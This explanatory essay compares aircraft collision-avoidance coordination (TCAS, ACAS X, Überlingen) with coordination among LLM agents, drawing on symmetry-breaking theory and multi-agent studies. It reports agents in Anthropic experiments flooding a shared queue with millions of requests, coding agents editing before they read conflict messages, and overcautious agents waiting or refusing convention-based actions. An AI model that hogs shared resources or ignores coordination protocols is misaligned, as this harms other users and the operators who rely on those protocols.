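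The risk ratio was 12.29% with TCAS on one aircraft, about an 8-fold reduction. With TCAS on both and both crews responding, it was 1.59%, about a 62-fold reduction. Two independent safeguards that each cut the risk 8-fold would together cut it about 64-fold, so coordination lets the second unit add nearly as much protection as an independent safeguard would. When one of the two crews didn't respond, as happened before the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, the ratio rose to 9.61%.

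These numbers depend heavily on the simulated traffic. Espindle and colleagues found higher risk ratios, and so a smaller benefit, with a model of European traffic. Aircraft in the European encounters were more often climbing or descending, which makes their altitude harder to predict. Asmar's simulations of two TCAS aircraft, which used different encounters drawn from US data, gave a ratio of only 0.25%. So I would treat 62 as a rough guide to the benefit. The risk ratio also includes the few near-collisions that TCAS itself causes.

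Asmar's results better show what coordination adds, because the thesis compares several schemes on the same 1.33 million encounters. When both aircraft had a prototype of ACAS X but did not coordinate, the risk ratio was 5.3%. A basic version of the leader-follower scheme lowered it to 0.66%, and a refined version to 0.19%.

The same prototype had a risk ratio of 1.5% to 2.1% against an aircraft with no avoidance system, depending on that aircraft's transponder. Two equipped aircraft that didn't coordinate therefore had a higher risk ratio than one equipped aircraft meeting an unequipped one. The encounters differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result is plausible because an aircraft that dodges in an unknown direction can be harder to avoid than one that flies straight.

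Asmar also tried doing without the restriction messages. The higher-address unit predicted the other unit's choice and took the opposite action. This reduced the risk ratio from 5.6% to 0.9% with perfect information about both aircraft's altitude and speed, but only from 5.5% to 3.5% with realistic sensor errors, because the two units' estimates of the encounter no longer matched. Two copies of one language model might have similar trouble predicting each other's actions if they had read different files.

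### ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of costs

TCAS uses many hand-written rules that project both aircraft along straight lines. Changing one rule can affect the others in ways that are hard to predict. ACAS X instead looks up the penalty for each possible advisory in a table and selects the advisory with the lowest penalty.

In Asmar's prototype, five variables describe the situation: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the current advisory, including whether the pilots have begun to follow it. Dividing each variable into steps gives about 15 million situations. For each situation *s* and advisory *a*, a computer calculates this in advance:

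cost(*s*, *a*) = immediate cost of *a* in *s* + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × lowest cost available in *s′*

P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that advisory *a* in situation *s* leads to situation *s′* one step later, and the sum covers every possible *s′*. The method, dynamic programming, starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards, so at each earlier moment it already has the costs of everything that could follow.

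The probabilities allow for an intruder whose vertical speed changes at random and for pilots who respond late. In the prototype, after a first advisory, a pilot has a one-in-six chance of starting to respond at each step.

People still decide what the system should try to avoid. Asmar's prototype assigns a penalty of 0.65 to a near-collision, 0.008 to a reversal and 0.005 to strengthening an advisory, so one near-collision counts as much as about 81 reversals. The designers settled on these numbers after several rounds of safety and operational tests. The table is optimal only for the penalties and probabilities they chose.

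Some of the resulting behaviour would be hard to write as a rule. If an intruder is at almost the same altitude and there is still time, the best action in the table may be to wait until it's clearer which aircraft will end up higher. Issuing no advisory may also be best when a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending would help.

During a flight, the system doesn't know the exact situation because its measurements contain errors. It keeps a belief state, which is a set of possible situations with a probability for each, and uses those probabilities to calculate the average cost of each action. If there is a 70% chance that the intruder is slightly above and a 30% chance that it is slightly below, the cost of climbing is 0.7 times its cost in the first case plus 0.3 times its cost in the second. TCAS uses a single best estimate, though it may hold back an advisory when its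 data are poor.

ACAS X coordinates using the same restrictions and addresses as TCAS. When the follower receives "do not climb", it adds a very large penalty to every upward advisory, so it selects a compatible one. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* describes ACAS X as fully interoperable with TCAS version 7.1 and as producing fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. The European Union accepts either system.

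Asmar also tested mixed pairs, which had a risk ratio of 0.21% or 0.26%, depending on which system had the lower address, compared with 0.25% for two TCAS aircraft and 0.19% for two with ACAS X. At least one aircraft received an advisory in 22% of encounters between two ACAS X aircraft and 50% of those between two TCAS aircraft. Although there were fewer near-collisions overall with the ACAS X prototype than with TCAS, it caused nearly twice as many new ones. An airline whose priority is to avoid making safe encounters dangerous might not consider this a clear improvement.

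### More than two aircraft

When several aircraft are threats at once, ACAS X looks up the costs for each one separately and then combines them. Asmar gives a made-up example with two intruders. For the first, doing nothing costs 13, climbing 11 and descending 7. For the second, the costs are 15, 0 and 8.

ACAS X compares the worst cost of each action across the intruders, which is 15 for doing nothing, 11 for climbing and 8 for descending, so it descends. Katz and colleagues call this max-min fusion because they use values, where higher is better, and the system picks the action with the highest worst-case value. Adding the costs would favour a climb, at 11 against 15 for a descent, because climbing is so safe with respect to the second intruder, even though it is much less safe with respect to the first. Adding would also count the cost of the same alert once per intruder, which could delay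 the alert.

TCAS chooses an advisory for each intruder, then reconciles the advisories using special rules. The resulting instruction may be to neither climb nor descend, and it may not achieve full separation from every intruder.

### Why left and right are harder than up and down

Up and down are the same directions for both aircraft, while left and right depend on which way each is facing. If one climbs and the other descends, they move apart in altitude, whatever their headings.

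When two aircraft meet head-on, they should turn in the same direction. If both turn right, they move apart, but if one turns right and the other left, both move towards the same side and may still collide. When one aircraft is overtaking another, they should turn in opposite directions. Katz and colleagues say the best choice is less clear when the aircraft's paths cross at an angle. A rule that each aircraft should turn the opposite way from the other would therefore work in some encounters but could cause a collision in others.

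ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large drones, issues turns because many drones can't climb or descend quickly enough. It needs a second table for coordination. The leader looks up its own turn in the first table, then uses the second to choose between sending "do not turn left" and "do not turn right". Engineers compute the second table much as they do the first, but with messages as the actions.

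Horizontal measurements are also worse than vertical ones. According to EUROCONTROL, the bearing error is typically no more than 5° but sometimes exceeds 30°. At 5 nautical miles, an error of 5° misplaces an aircraft sideways by about 2,700 feet, while its altitude is reported in steps of 100 feet or less. Pilots must therefore not turn based on the TCAS traffic display alone.

Software agents sometimes have an equivalent of up and down. Two calendar assistants, for example, agree on which of two slots is earlier, so "do not move earlier" would mean the same thing to both. Two agents redesigning the same program have no such shared direction.

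### Why so little communication is enough

Aircraft could cooperate more fully by pooling all their sensor data and choosing the best joint action, but Katz and colleagues say that this requires more communication and is difficult when the data are very uncertain. Without pooled data, finding the best joint plan is computationally intractable, because the number of possible plans grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead. Asmar cites earlier work on ACAS X in which a jointly optimised plan did worse than the simpler leader-follower scheme.

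The simpler scheme works because aircraft have few actions to choose from, and every action that matters for coordination is either upward or downward. Any upward advisory is compatible with any downward one, so the restriction needs to convey only one bit. If some climbs were compatible with only some descents, the aircraft would have to describe their plans in more detail.

Unique addresses let two aircraft break a tie without negotiating. The same aircraft would win every tie with a particular neighbour, but this hardly matters when the loser only has to descend instead of climb. It would matter more for two AI agents competing for a budget, since the one with the higher address would always lose the money.

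Most encounters involve only two aircraft, which matters because if one climbs and the other descends, a third can't do the opposite of both. Asmar cites a count of 3,803 encounters with more than one threat over nine months, 95% of which involved three aircraft. The model that Espindle and colleagues used drew on 393,077 encounters between pairs, also from nine months of US radar data. If the two counts are comparable, only about one encounter in a hundred involved more than two aircraft. In a busy code repository, a higher proportion of conflicts could easily involve more than two agents.

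The short message is also only a small part of what each aircraft learns about the other. Each one measures the other's distance and altitude about once a second, so it doesn't rely on the other to describe its plans. An AI agent usually can't observe what another agent is about to do, so it would need to get much more from messages, and it would have to read them before acting. A TCAS unit always checks for a message before it chooses an escape, but the coding agents that Mediratta and colleagues studied often began editing before they had read theirs.

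## Can AI agents break ties and settle on conventions by themselves?

Two TCAS units that choose the same direction can separate because each transponder has its own address. Two copies of a language model with the same instructions may have no such difference. If they also see the same situation, they tend to make the same choice and, after a clash, the same correction. Computer scientists proved around 1980 that some groups of identical machines can never break such a tie, whatever program they run. LLM agents don't quite fit the proofs, because they choose their words partly at random, but they often keep making matching choices anyway.

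### Why identical parties can't choose differently

The standard illustration is the dining philosophers problem, which goes back to Edsger Dijkstra in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. They all follow the same rule, which is to take the left fork, wait for the right one, eat, and put both down. If all five get hungry at once, each takes the left fork and then waits for a neighbour who is also waiting, so they deadlock. Having each philosopher give up after a minute and try again a minute later doesn't help, because all five put down and pick up their forks at the same time.

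Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that no fixed rule solves the dining philosophers problem if the philosophers are identical, start in the same state and have no central scheduler or central memory. In their proof, the philosophers take turns, each taking one small step per round. They begin each round in the same state, so they all take the same step and end the round in the same state. Neighbours share a fork, so the philosophers can't all be eating at once, which means none of them ever eats.

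Dana Angluin had published a related result in 1980 about machines in a ring that must elect a leader. Aspnes explains in *Leader election* that if every machine runs the same program from the same state, they all declare themselves leader as soon as one does. Exchanging messages doesn't help, because identical machines send identical messages.

The solution is to make the parties differ, for example by giving them identity numbers. If even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left, they can't deadlock, because a deadlock requires everyone to be holding the fork on the same side. Someone can also assign roles in advance, such as having one philosopher take the left fork first while the others start with the right.

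Lehmann and Rabin used randomness instead. Each philosopher tosses a coin to decide which fork to take first, waits until it is free, picks it up, then checks the other. If the other fork is taken, the philosopher puts the first one down and tosses again. The chance that all five start on the same side is 1 in 16, and if they do, they soon toss again. Lehmann and Rabin proved that the group deadlocks with probability zero, even if an adversary who knows every past toss decides who moves next.

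Their guarantee still allows one philosopher to starve while the others eat, and preventing this took a more elaborate algorithm. It also sets no deadline, since the coins could keep matching for any length of time. Both algorithms assume a round table. Herescu and Palamidessi (2001) showed in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* that neither works on arbitrary layouts, and proposed a different algorithm based on random priorities. Software agents share files and budgets in irregular patterns, so this limit could affect them.

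Agents can also give themselves random ID numbers. Boldi, Shammah and colleagues note in *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks* that the length of these numbers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the group's size. If 100 agents each draw a 20-bit number, for example, the chance that any two match is about 0.5%. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes how agents can then exchange their numbers in one round of messages and rank themselves.

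### Language models at the philosophers' table

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested whether LLMs can solve the problem without a rule. In each episode, five copies of one model played the philosophers, and each could grab a fork, release its forks or wait. In simultaneous mode, all five acted at once. In sequential mode, they took turns and could see whether their neighbours had taken the forks beside them. The table shows how often the models deadlocked over 20 or 30 episodes without messages, and includes a program that acted at random.

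| Model | Simultaneous | Sequential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random actions | 13% | 0% |

When all five agents acted at once, no model did better than the random program, though GPT-5.2's result was too close to the program's to be sure. Taking turns solved the problem for three of the five models. The other two, Claude and Grok, mostly ran out of time because their agents waited too much. About 36% of the actions Claude's agents took in failed episodes were waits, compared with 11% for Gemini's agents in the same mode.

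These rates probably overstate how often a real system would get stuck permanently. In DPBench, an episode counts as a deadlock as soon as every philosopher holds exactly one fork, even though any of them could release theirs on the next turn. The models tested also date from 2025.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept the worst performer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in simultaneous mode and changed the conditions around it:

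| Condition | Deadlock | Meals per time step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules only, no stated goal | 100% | 0 |
| Standard instructions | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Advice to predict what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two now and then | 0% | 0.28 |
| Even numbers start on the right, odd on the left | 0% | 0.73 |

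One round of messages made almost no difference. With Llama 4 Maverick, the deadlock rate rose from 77% to 93%, although this could be due to chance. The agents sent their messages at the same time, so none knew the others' plans when it announced its own. With three rounds they could revise their plans, and small differences between their first messages may have helped them coordinate. Even then, they did what they had announced only 76% of the time. Remembering the last three or five turns didn't noticeably help.

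The even-odd rule added one paragraph to the instructions and no extra messages, and it produced the most meals. It also distributed them least evenly, with a fairness score of 0.41 (1 would mean equal shares), compared with 0.69 for three rounds of messages. Uneven distribution is the usual drawback of a fixed tie-break, and here it left the agents that lost ties with fewer meals.

Larger groups deadlocked less often. With ten philosophers, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10%, probably because a deadlock requires all ten to hold the fork on the same side. This is weak evidence about a shared budget, where more agents usually means more competition. Each changed condition had only 20 to 30 episodes, and Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested all of them except group size and single-round messages on only one model.

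### One branch name and 2.4 million requests

The same thing happens in less artificial settings. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the code repository) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a swarm had to build something impressive, over half chose a ray tracer, which renders realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself, although they could have asked one another first.

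Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, the software around it and the context they have seen, so agents that are alike in all three behave alike, even when they have thousands of reasonable options. The company expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different histories and come from different developers, but still less than among people in the same position.

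The branch name problem is easy to fix if each agent adds its identity number to the name. The problem in another of Anthropic's experiments is harder to fix because the agents had to share a system with limited bandwidth. They managed queues of jobs for the system and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

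Early Ethernet networks had a similar problem, because many computers shared one cable and two messages sent at once garbled each other. They solved it with randomized backoff, in which each computer randomly waits either zero or one short time slot after a first collision. Two computers then have a 1 in 2 chance of colliding again. If they do, they choose from four slots, and after another collision they choose from eight, so the chance falls to 1 in 4 and then 1 in 8. The probability that all three retries fail is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8, or 1 in 64.

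The doubling also adjusts to the number of computers without anyone having to count them. If ten computers each pick one of two slots at random, each has a 1 in 512 chance of getting a slot to itself. That chance rises to 56% with 16 slots and 93% with 128.

In the job queue, a program that asks 30 times a second sends 108,000 requests an hour. A program that waited about a second after its first refusal, then doubled the wait after each further refusal, would send about a dozen. This would prevent the excess requests, but it wouldn't create more bandwidth or put urgent jobs first. It also depends on programs choosing to wait, unless the queue's owner ignores those that ask too often.

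### How far can randomness and roles go?

LLMs already have some randomness because they normally sample each word from a range of likely ones. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often this randomness can prevent collisions. Suppose two agents must choose different targets from a set of eight, and each draws independently from the same probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₈. They collide with probability *p*₁² + … + *p*₈², which has a minimum of 1/8 when every target is equally likely, so they succeed at most 7/8 of the time. To collect all eight targets in four steps without a collision, they must also succeed with six, four and two targets left. The probability of succeeding at every step is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. Changing the model or sampling temperature cannot raise this limit as long as both agents draw from the same probabilities.

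More randomness also makes it harder for agents to agree when a task requires it. Yuan and colleagues gave two copies of a Qwen model ten steps to collect eight targets. On some tasks, exactly one agent had to pick each target, and on others both had to pick the same one. With an ordinary prompt, the pair finished 41% of the tasks that required different choices and 97% of those that required matching ones. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports the same pattern in simple two-player games. Telling a model that its partner was a copy of itself helped when the two had to match, but could hurt when they had to differ.

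Asking the agents to predict each other's choices raised success from 41% to 73% on the tasks that required different choices. But their predictions on those tasks were right only about 30% of the time, compared with more than 90% on the tasks that required matching choices, where the agents hardly needed predictions.

Yuan and colleagues also found that a name alone doesn't break a tie. When they called one agent Leader and the other Follower and turned off sampling randomness, the pair finished none of the tasks that required different choices, because nothing connected the names to particular targets. They then had each agent work out whether a target needs one agent or both, divide the work for the whole team, and take the part that belongs to its role. Success rose to 99% on the tasks that required different choices and 100% on the others. Agents therefore need a shared rule for what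 each identity does, as well as the identities themselves. Copies of one model may derive the same rule from the same scene, but Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that agents with different styles of reasoning may derive different ones.

### Conventions and social laws

A rule such as "the lower number goes first" is a convention, because "the higher number goes first" would work equally well. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic analysis in his 1969 book *Convention*. Roughly, a convention is a regular way of solving a recurring coordination problem that people follow because they expect others to, and would give up if the others all did something else. Driving on the right is the usual example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts conventions with eating and sleeping, which everyone does, but not by convention.

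Lewis's definition doesn't require anyone to have chosen the rule. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) studied "social laws", rules that designers choose before the programs run so that software from many programmers can coexist. They applied these laws to mobile robots. A law such as "keep to the right" restricts what each robot may do, but it removes the need for a central controller or a negotiation every time two robots meet. Banning all movement would also prevent collisions, so the law has to leave each robot enough freedom to do its job.

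The TCAS address rule is a social law in this sense. The question is how much of this work LLM agents could do themselves.

### Conventions do form among copies of one model

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with a naming game. In each turn, two agents were drawn at random from a population of 24, and each picked one of the same ten letters as a name. Both won 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included only its last five encounters and didn't mention the population.

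With three of the four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole population was using one name by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also converged, as did populations with 26 names to choose from.

However, when the full alphabet was available, the populations always settled on A as the name, because individual agents overwhelmingly preferred it. Such preferences are a good reason to take the random delay in a backoff scheme from an ordinary random number generator instead of asking the model for one.

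A group could also develop a preference that its members lacked at the start. In a version with only Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 began by choosing M 51% of the time, which is no different from chance. But they reacted differently to mirror-image histories. After one pair of failures, they chose M 85% of the time, but after the same failures with the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time. As the encounters accumulated, the populations drifted towards M, which a developer would not have predicted from testing one agent with no history.

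Ashery and colleagues then introduced agents that always used the other name, to see how many it took to convert everyone else. The share needed ranged from 2% of the population with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2, depending on the model and which name the majority was using. The Llama 3 population had 48 members, so 2% was a single agent. With Llama 3.1, populations that started on the weaker name abandoned it without outside pressure. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

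Critics have argued that the models may be reproducing what they learned about such games in training, and that repeating a word that has just worked is trivial for a model. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the rules are those of the standard experiment, and that repetition doesn't explain why some names win more often or why small groups can overturn an established name. For coordination, the source of the behaviour matters less than whether it holds up in unfamiliar settings, which can't be shown by a game where the names are single letters and the agents have very short memories. Each population also consisted of copies of one model, which is the easiest case.

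### When two conventions meet

A convention that works within one group can fail when that group meets another with a different convention. In Hammond and colleagues' ambulance experiment, one driving model was trained to pull right and the other to pull left. Both received the same description of each scene from a third model, so the failures came from their conflicting training rather than from misreading the road.

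Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents with the same goal can coordinate by having one announce its plan and the others follow. But the agents first need to agree on who announces. In DPBench, all five agents announced at once, so their messages needed several rounds to be useful.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studied what models do when they have no convention and can't discuss one. In the simplest game, the first player sees a cat or a dog and the second has to guess which. Both gain 10 points for a right guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. The first player can switch on a light without losing any points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the second player sees the animal. The light would earn more if both players knew what it meant, but with a stranger the first player does better to remove the wall, which guarantees 5 points.

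Many models used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro found no reason to prefer either meaning, then decided that "on" usually means cat. GPT-5.2, playing the other side, called "light on = dog" the natural convention. Models that wrote a complete strategy as code often relied on alphabetical order, which puts cat before dog. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so two agents reading the same website in different languages could reach opposite conclusions.

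When GPT-5.2 knew that its partner was a copy of itself, it removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from 75%. It turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the light gave no information about the animal.

More capable models weren't reliably better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, usually removed the wall, while several much larger ones didn't. More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. These results are some evidence against Hammond and colleagues' expectation that miscoordination will decline as models improve, at least when the agents can't communicate beforehand.

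Hayler and colleagues gave every agent the same written principle, which was to reject any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. The agents then consistently removed the wall, but in games where they could have built up a convention through play, they kept choosing the safe option. Yuan and colleagues gave their own agents this principle and saw a similar trade-off. Success rose from 41% to 57% on tasks that required different choices, but fell from 97% to 67% on tasks that required matching ones. Hayler and colleagues consider too much caution the lesser fault, which seems right when a wrong guess would have serious consequences and a safe option exists, but two aircraft on a collision course have no safe option.

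### Which conventions can be left to emerge?

Agents can probably settle on a convention if they meet repeatedly, can see whether they made the same choice, lose little when they didn't, and don't benefit more from one option than another. Examples include conventions for labeling bug reports and for laying out a shared notes file. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on such practices, though it expects the results to depend on the agents' instructions and on the model. Writing down the agreed convention would also help agents from other developers, which may have different habits.

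People should fix a convention beforehand if it has to work at the first encounter. Two agents that choose at random from ten names match only one time in ten, and the populations in the naming game learned from many such failures. Such failures are acceptable when agents are choosing a label, but not when they are handling a payment or a clinic's last appointment of the day. The conventions to fix beforehand include tie-breaking rules, such as who hands out identity numbers and what each number entitles its holder to do. They also include a fallback for an agent that meets a stranger and doesn't know which convention applies.

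A convention also needs to be set in writing, and probably enforced, if someone could profit from changing it. Conventions that depend on agents' recent experience are easy to manipulate. With one of the models that Ashery and colleagues tested, a single agent that never changed its choice was enough to change the group's convention. A written rule doesn't drift this way if the agents follow it.

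Agents should not use a permanent ranking to break ties when the loser gives up something valuable. The host of a shared calendar could instead assign each agent a new random number for every dispute, so that each wins about as often as its rivals. The agents would still need to know in advance that the lower number wins.

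## What happens when a participant ignores the protocol or never had it?

On 1 July 2002, TCAS gave two aircraft at 36,000 feet over southern Germany opposite advisories in the same second, as designed. One crew followed TCAS and the other followed the air traffic controller. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the advisories, near Überlingen, and all 71 people on board died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the sequence from flight recorders and a damaged TCAS memory chip.

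### Fifty seconds over Überlingen

One aircraft was a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona. The other was a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots, flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Their paths crossed at right angles. Both had the same model of TCAS, and the BFU found no sign of a malfunction in either.

A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. His colleague was resting, and he was moving between two screens to handle a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict warning and his main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone him.

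| Time left | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 s | | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 s | Tells the Tupolev to descend | | |
| 36 s | | "Climb, climb", as the pilots begin to descend | "Descend, descend", and the pilot complies |
| 29 s | Repeats the instruction | Continues to descend | |
| 22 s | | | "Increase descent", and the pilot complies |
| 13 s | Doesn't hear the Boeing's report | | Reports a TCAS descent |
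| 8 s | | "Increase climb", but the descent continues | |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no assigned role on this flight, pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down." The controller saw the Tupolev descending, thought he had solved the problem, and went back to the late arrival. He did not know about the advisories because TCAS did not send them to his screen.

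Either instruction could have prevented the collision without the other. The BFU concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have done so if TCAS hadn't reacted. It also assumed that the Tupolev crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first.

The Tupolev crew's documents didn't settle whether to follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. The aircraft's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but it also ranked the controller's instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision. ICAO's procedures left the choice to the pilots' judgement, and the manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. The pilots had passed a TCAS course but had never practised using the system in a simulator. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* attributes the accident to two crews who each followed their own training.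 That slightly overstates how closely the Tupolev crew followed theirs, because the manual prohibited manoeuvring against the advisory, as they did.

### The advisory outranks the controller

Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow an advisory even if a controller gives a contrary instruction before, during or after it. This is now the rule. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation office FOCA, describes an obligation to act on advisories immediately, whatever air traffic control has instructed.

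TCAS's priority has limits. The BFU's recommendation made an exception for cases where obeying TCAS would be too dangerous, and the Tupolev's manual gave ground-collision warnings priority over TCAS. The priority also ends once the conflict is over, when the crew return to the controller's last instruction.

Controllers have a matching duty not to try to change an aircraft's flight path once its crew report that they are following an advisory. That rule already existed in 2002, but it depended on a radio call. The Boeing's pilot was alone at the controls when the advisory came, and the frequency was busy. The crew's report went out 23 seconds after the advisory, and other transmissions drowned it out.

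### Reversing when one side doesn't comply

In 2002, TCAS could reverse an advisory only under strict conditions. At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first advisory, and at least four had to remain. The reversal had to be expected to provide more separation than the original plan, and the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing were descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, so neither crew received a reversal. According to the BFU, the conditions were meant to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made crews lose trust in the system.

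The address rule added another weakness, because it entitles the unit with the lower address to reverse the plan. At Überlingen that unit was on the Tupolev, whose crew were disregarding the plan.

Version 7.1 of TCAS, published in 2008, checks whether its own aircraft is following the advisory. It also detects when two aircraft are climbing or descending together, and can reverse the advisories sooner than earlier versions. If a crew descends despite an instruction to climb, the system can switch their advisory to a descent and the other aircraft's to a climb.

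*Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 Using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* (Chludzinski, 2009) compared Version 7.1 with the old version in simulated encounters. When one of two TCAS crews ignored its advisory, the new version prevented 648 near-collisions that the old one had allowed, but caused or failed to prevent 40 that the old one had avoided. When only one aircraft had TCAS, the figures were 223 and 18. When both crews complied, the new version prevented no additional near-collisions, and there were 23 new ones.

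The engineers had designed these encounters to push TCAS to its limits, so the counts don't measure how often such events happen in real traffic. Most of the 23 also involved steep climbs or descents and an unusual combination of equipment. Still, protecting against people who ignore the protocol left those who follow it slightly worse off. The designers accepted this because, as Chludzinski explains, the original assumption that pilots would always comply had proved false.

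The simulations also included only pilots who complied perfectly or did nothing. The FAA notes that in the two events that prompted the change, Überlingen and a near-collision in Japan in 2001, pilots flew in the opposite direction to their advisories, which is worse than doing nothing.

### How often do pilots comply?

EUROCONTROL analysts used a year of radar recordings from the core of Europe, covering about nine million flight hours, to measure how often crews follow collision-avoidance advisories. Drozdowski and Michalski report in *What's Going On Up There?* that crews followed only 38% of advisories. In 58% of cases, they did not follow the advisory or flew the opposite way. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, puts the share of opposite manoeuvres at 34%.

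Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but crews were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly. Compliance was lowest for plain instructions to climb or descend. FlightGlobal reports that it never exceeded 30%, and that about half of pilots didn't reach the required vertical speed.

Pilots report better compliance than radar data shows. In a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, summarised in EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, pilots said they had not followed 15% of advisories and had responded in the opposite direction to 6%. Part of the gap probably comes from pilots who climbed too gently, which counts as a failure on radar but may not feel like one in the cockpit. That can't explain the difference in opposite responses.

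The radar study doesn't show how much this reduces safety, and EUROCONTROL says it was not well placed to measure that. But TCAS depends heavily on compliance. In the simulations by Espindle and colleagues, the risk ratio was six times as high when one of two crews didn't respond.

The radar study didn't examine why pilots fail to comply. The most common reason in the survey, given for 45% of the advisories not followed, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. This is understandable, but the Tupolev crew had also seen the Boeing, and the navigator thought it would pass beneath them.

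False alarms probably contribute to non-compliance. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS has produced many nuisance alerts as traffic has become denser, especially near busy airports where some pilots are keeping their distance by eye, and that these alerts can reduce trust. A pilot who has already spotted the other aircraft may well regard the advisory as another false alarm. Neither source measures how much of the non-compliance false alarms explain.

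Some crews receive no avoidance instructions. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports an average of 50 aircraft a day flying in a mode that gives only traffic advisories. Airbus has added one function to the equipment that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace and another that helps crews follow them.

Even if false alarms don't lead a language model to ignore the protocol, they can frustrate its user. Someone whose coding agent keeps stopping for conflicts that don't exist, as agents did under Nikolaev's system, will look for the setting that turns the protocol off.

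### Aircraft outside the protocol

TCAS doesn't need every aircraft to take part fully. It can direct its crew away from an aircraft that has only an altitude-reporting transponder, although the two can't coordinate. It offers no protection against an aircraft with no working transponder. Some designs from the 1960s and 1970s required both aircraft to carry the same avoidance equipment. The FAA explains that their successor used transponders that airliners, military aircraft and many light aircraft already had, so the first aircraft to install it gained protection from most of the others.

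The collision over Washington in January 2025 happened too low for TCAS to tell either crew how to avoid it. The airliner had TCAS, and the army helicopter had a transponder but no TCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the airliner's crew heard "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision. They received no instruction to climb because they were about to land and the aircraft met at about 300 feet. To avoid ordering manoeuvres close to the ground, TCAS gives no resolution advisories below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending, or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. Installing TCAS on the helicopter would therefore not have produced an instruction for either crew at that height.

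A shared code repository will have similar outsiders, such as people who edit files by hand and old scripts that nobody maintains. The host can't make them negotiate, but it can put their changes in the record that the agents check. It should also identify when the protocol is switched off, such as during an emergency repair, and prevent conflicts some other way. For instance, if agents must not pause during a repair, the host could lock the affected files beforehand.

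### When the user says "finish" and the protocol says "yield"

An LLM agent can face conflicting instructions, as the Tupolev crew did. Its user may tell it to finish a change tonight while the protocol requires it to stop because another agent is editing the same file.

AI companies' published rules for their models already rank instructions by source. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's specification puts the company's own rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's above the user's. Text that arrives through a tool has no authority unless someone higher in that order grants it. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should treat instructions from agents it isn't working for as information rather than orders.

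By default, then, a request to stop from a stranger's agent ranks below the user's instruction to finish. This is sensible because anyone can write such a request, but it gives the protocol roughly the status TCAS had in the Tupolev's manual, as a useful addition to the main authority.

The developer could raise that status by instructing the agent to pause whenever the repository reports a conflict, whatever the user has said. The developer has to do this before the task begins, because the user's instruction nearly always comes first, and BFU thought that the order of the two instructions made the difference at Überlingen. An agent that starts to weigh the two only when they conflict may do no better than the instructor who overruled his copilot.

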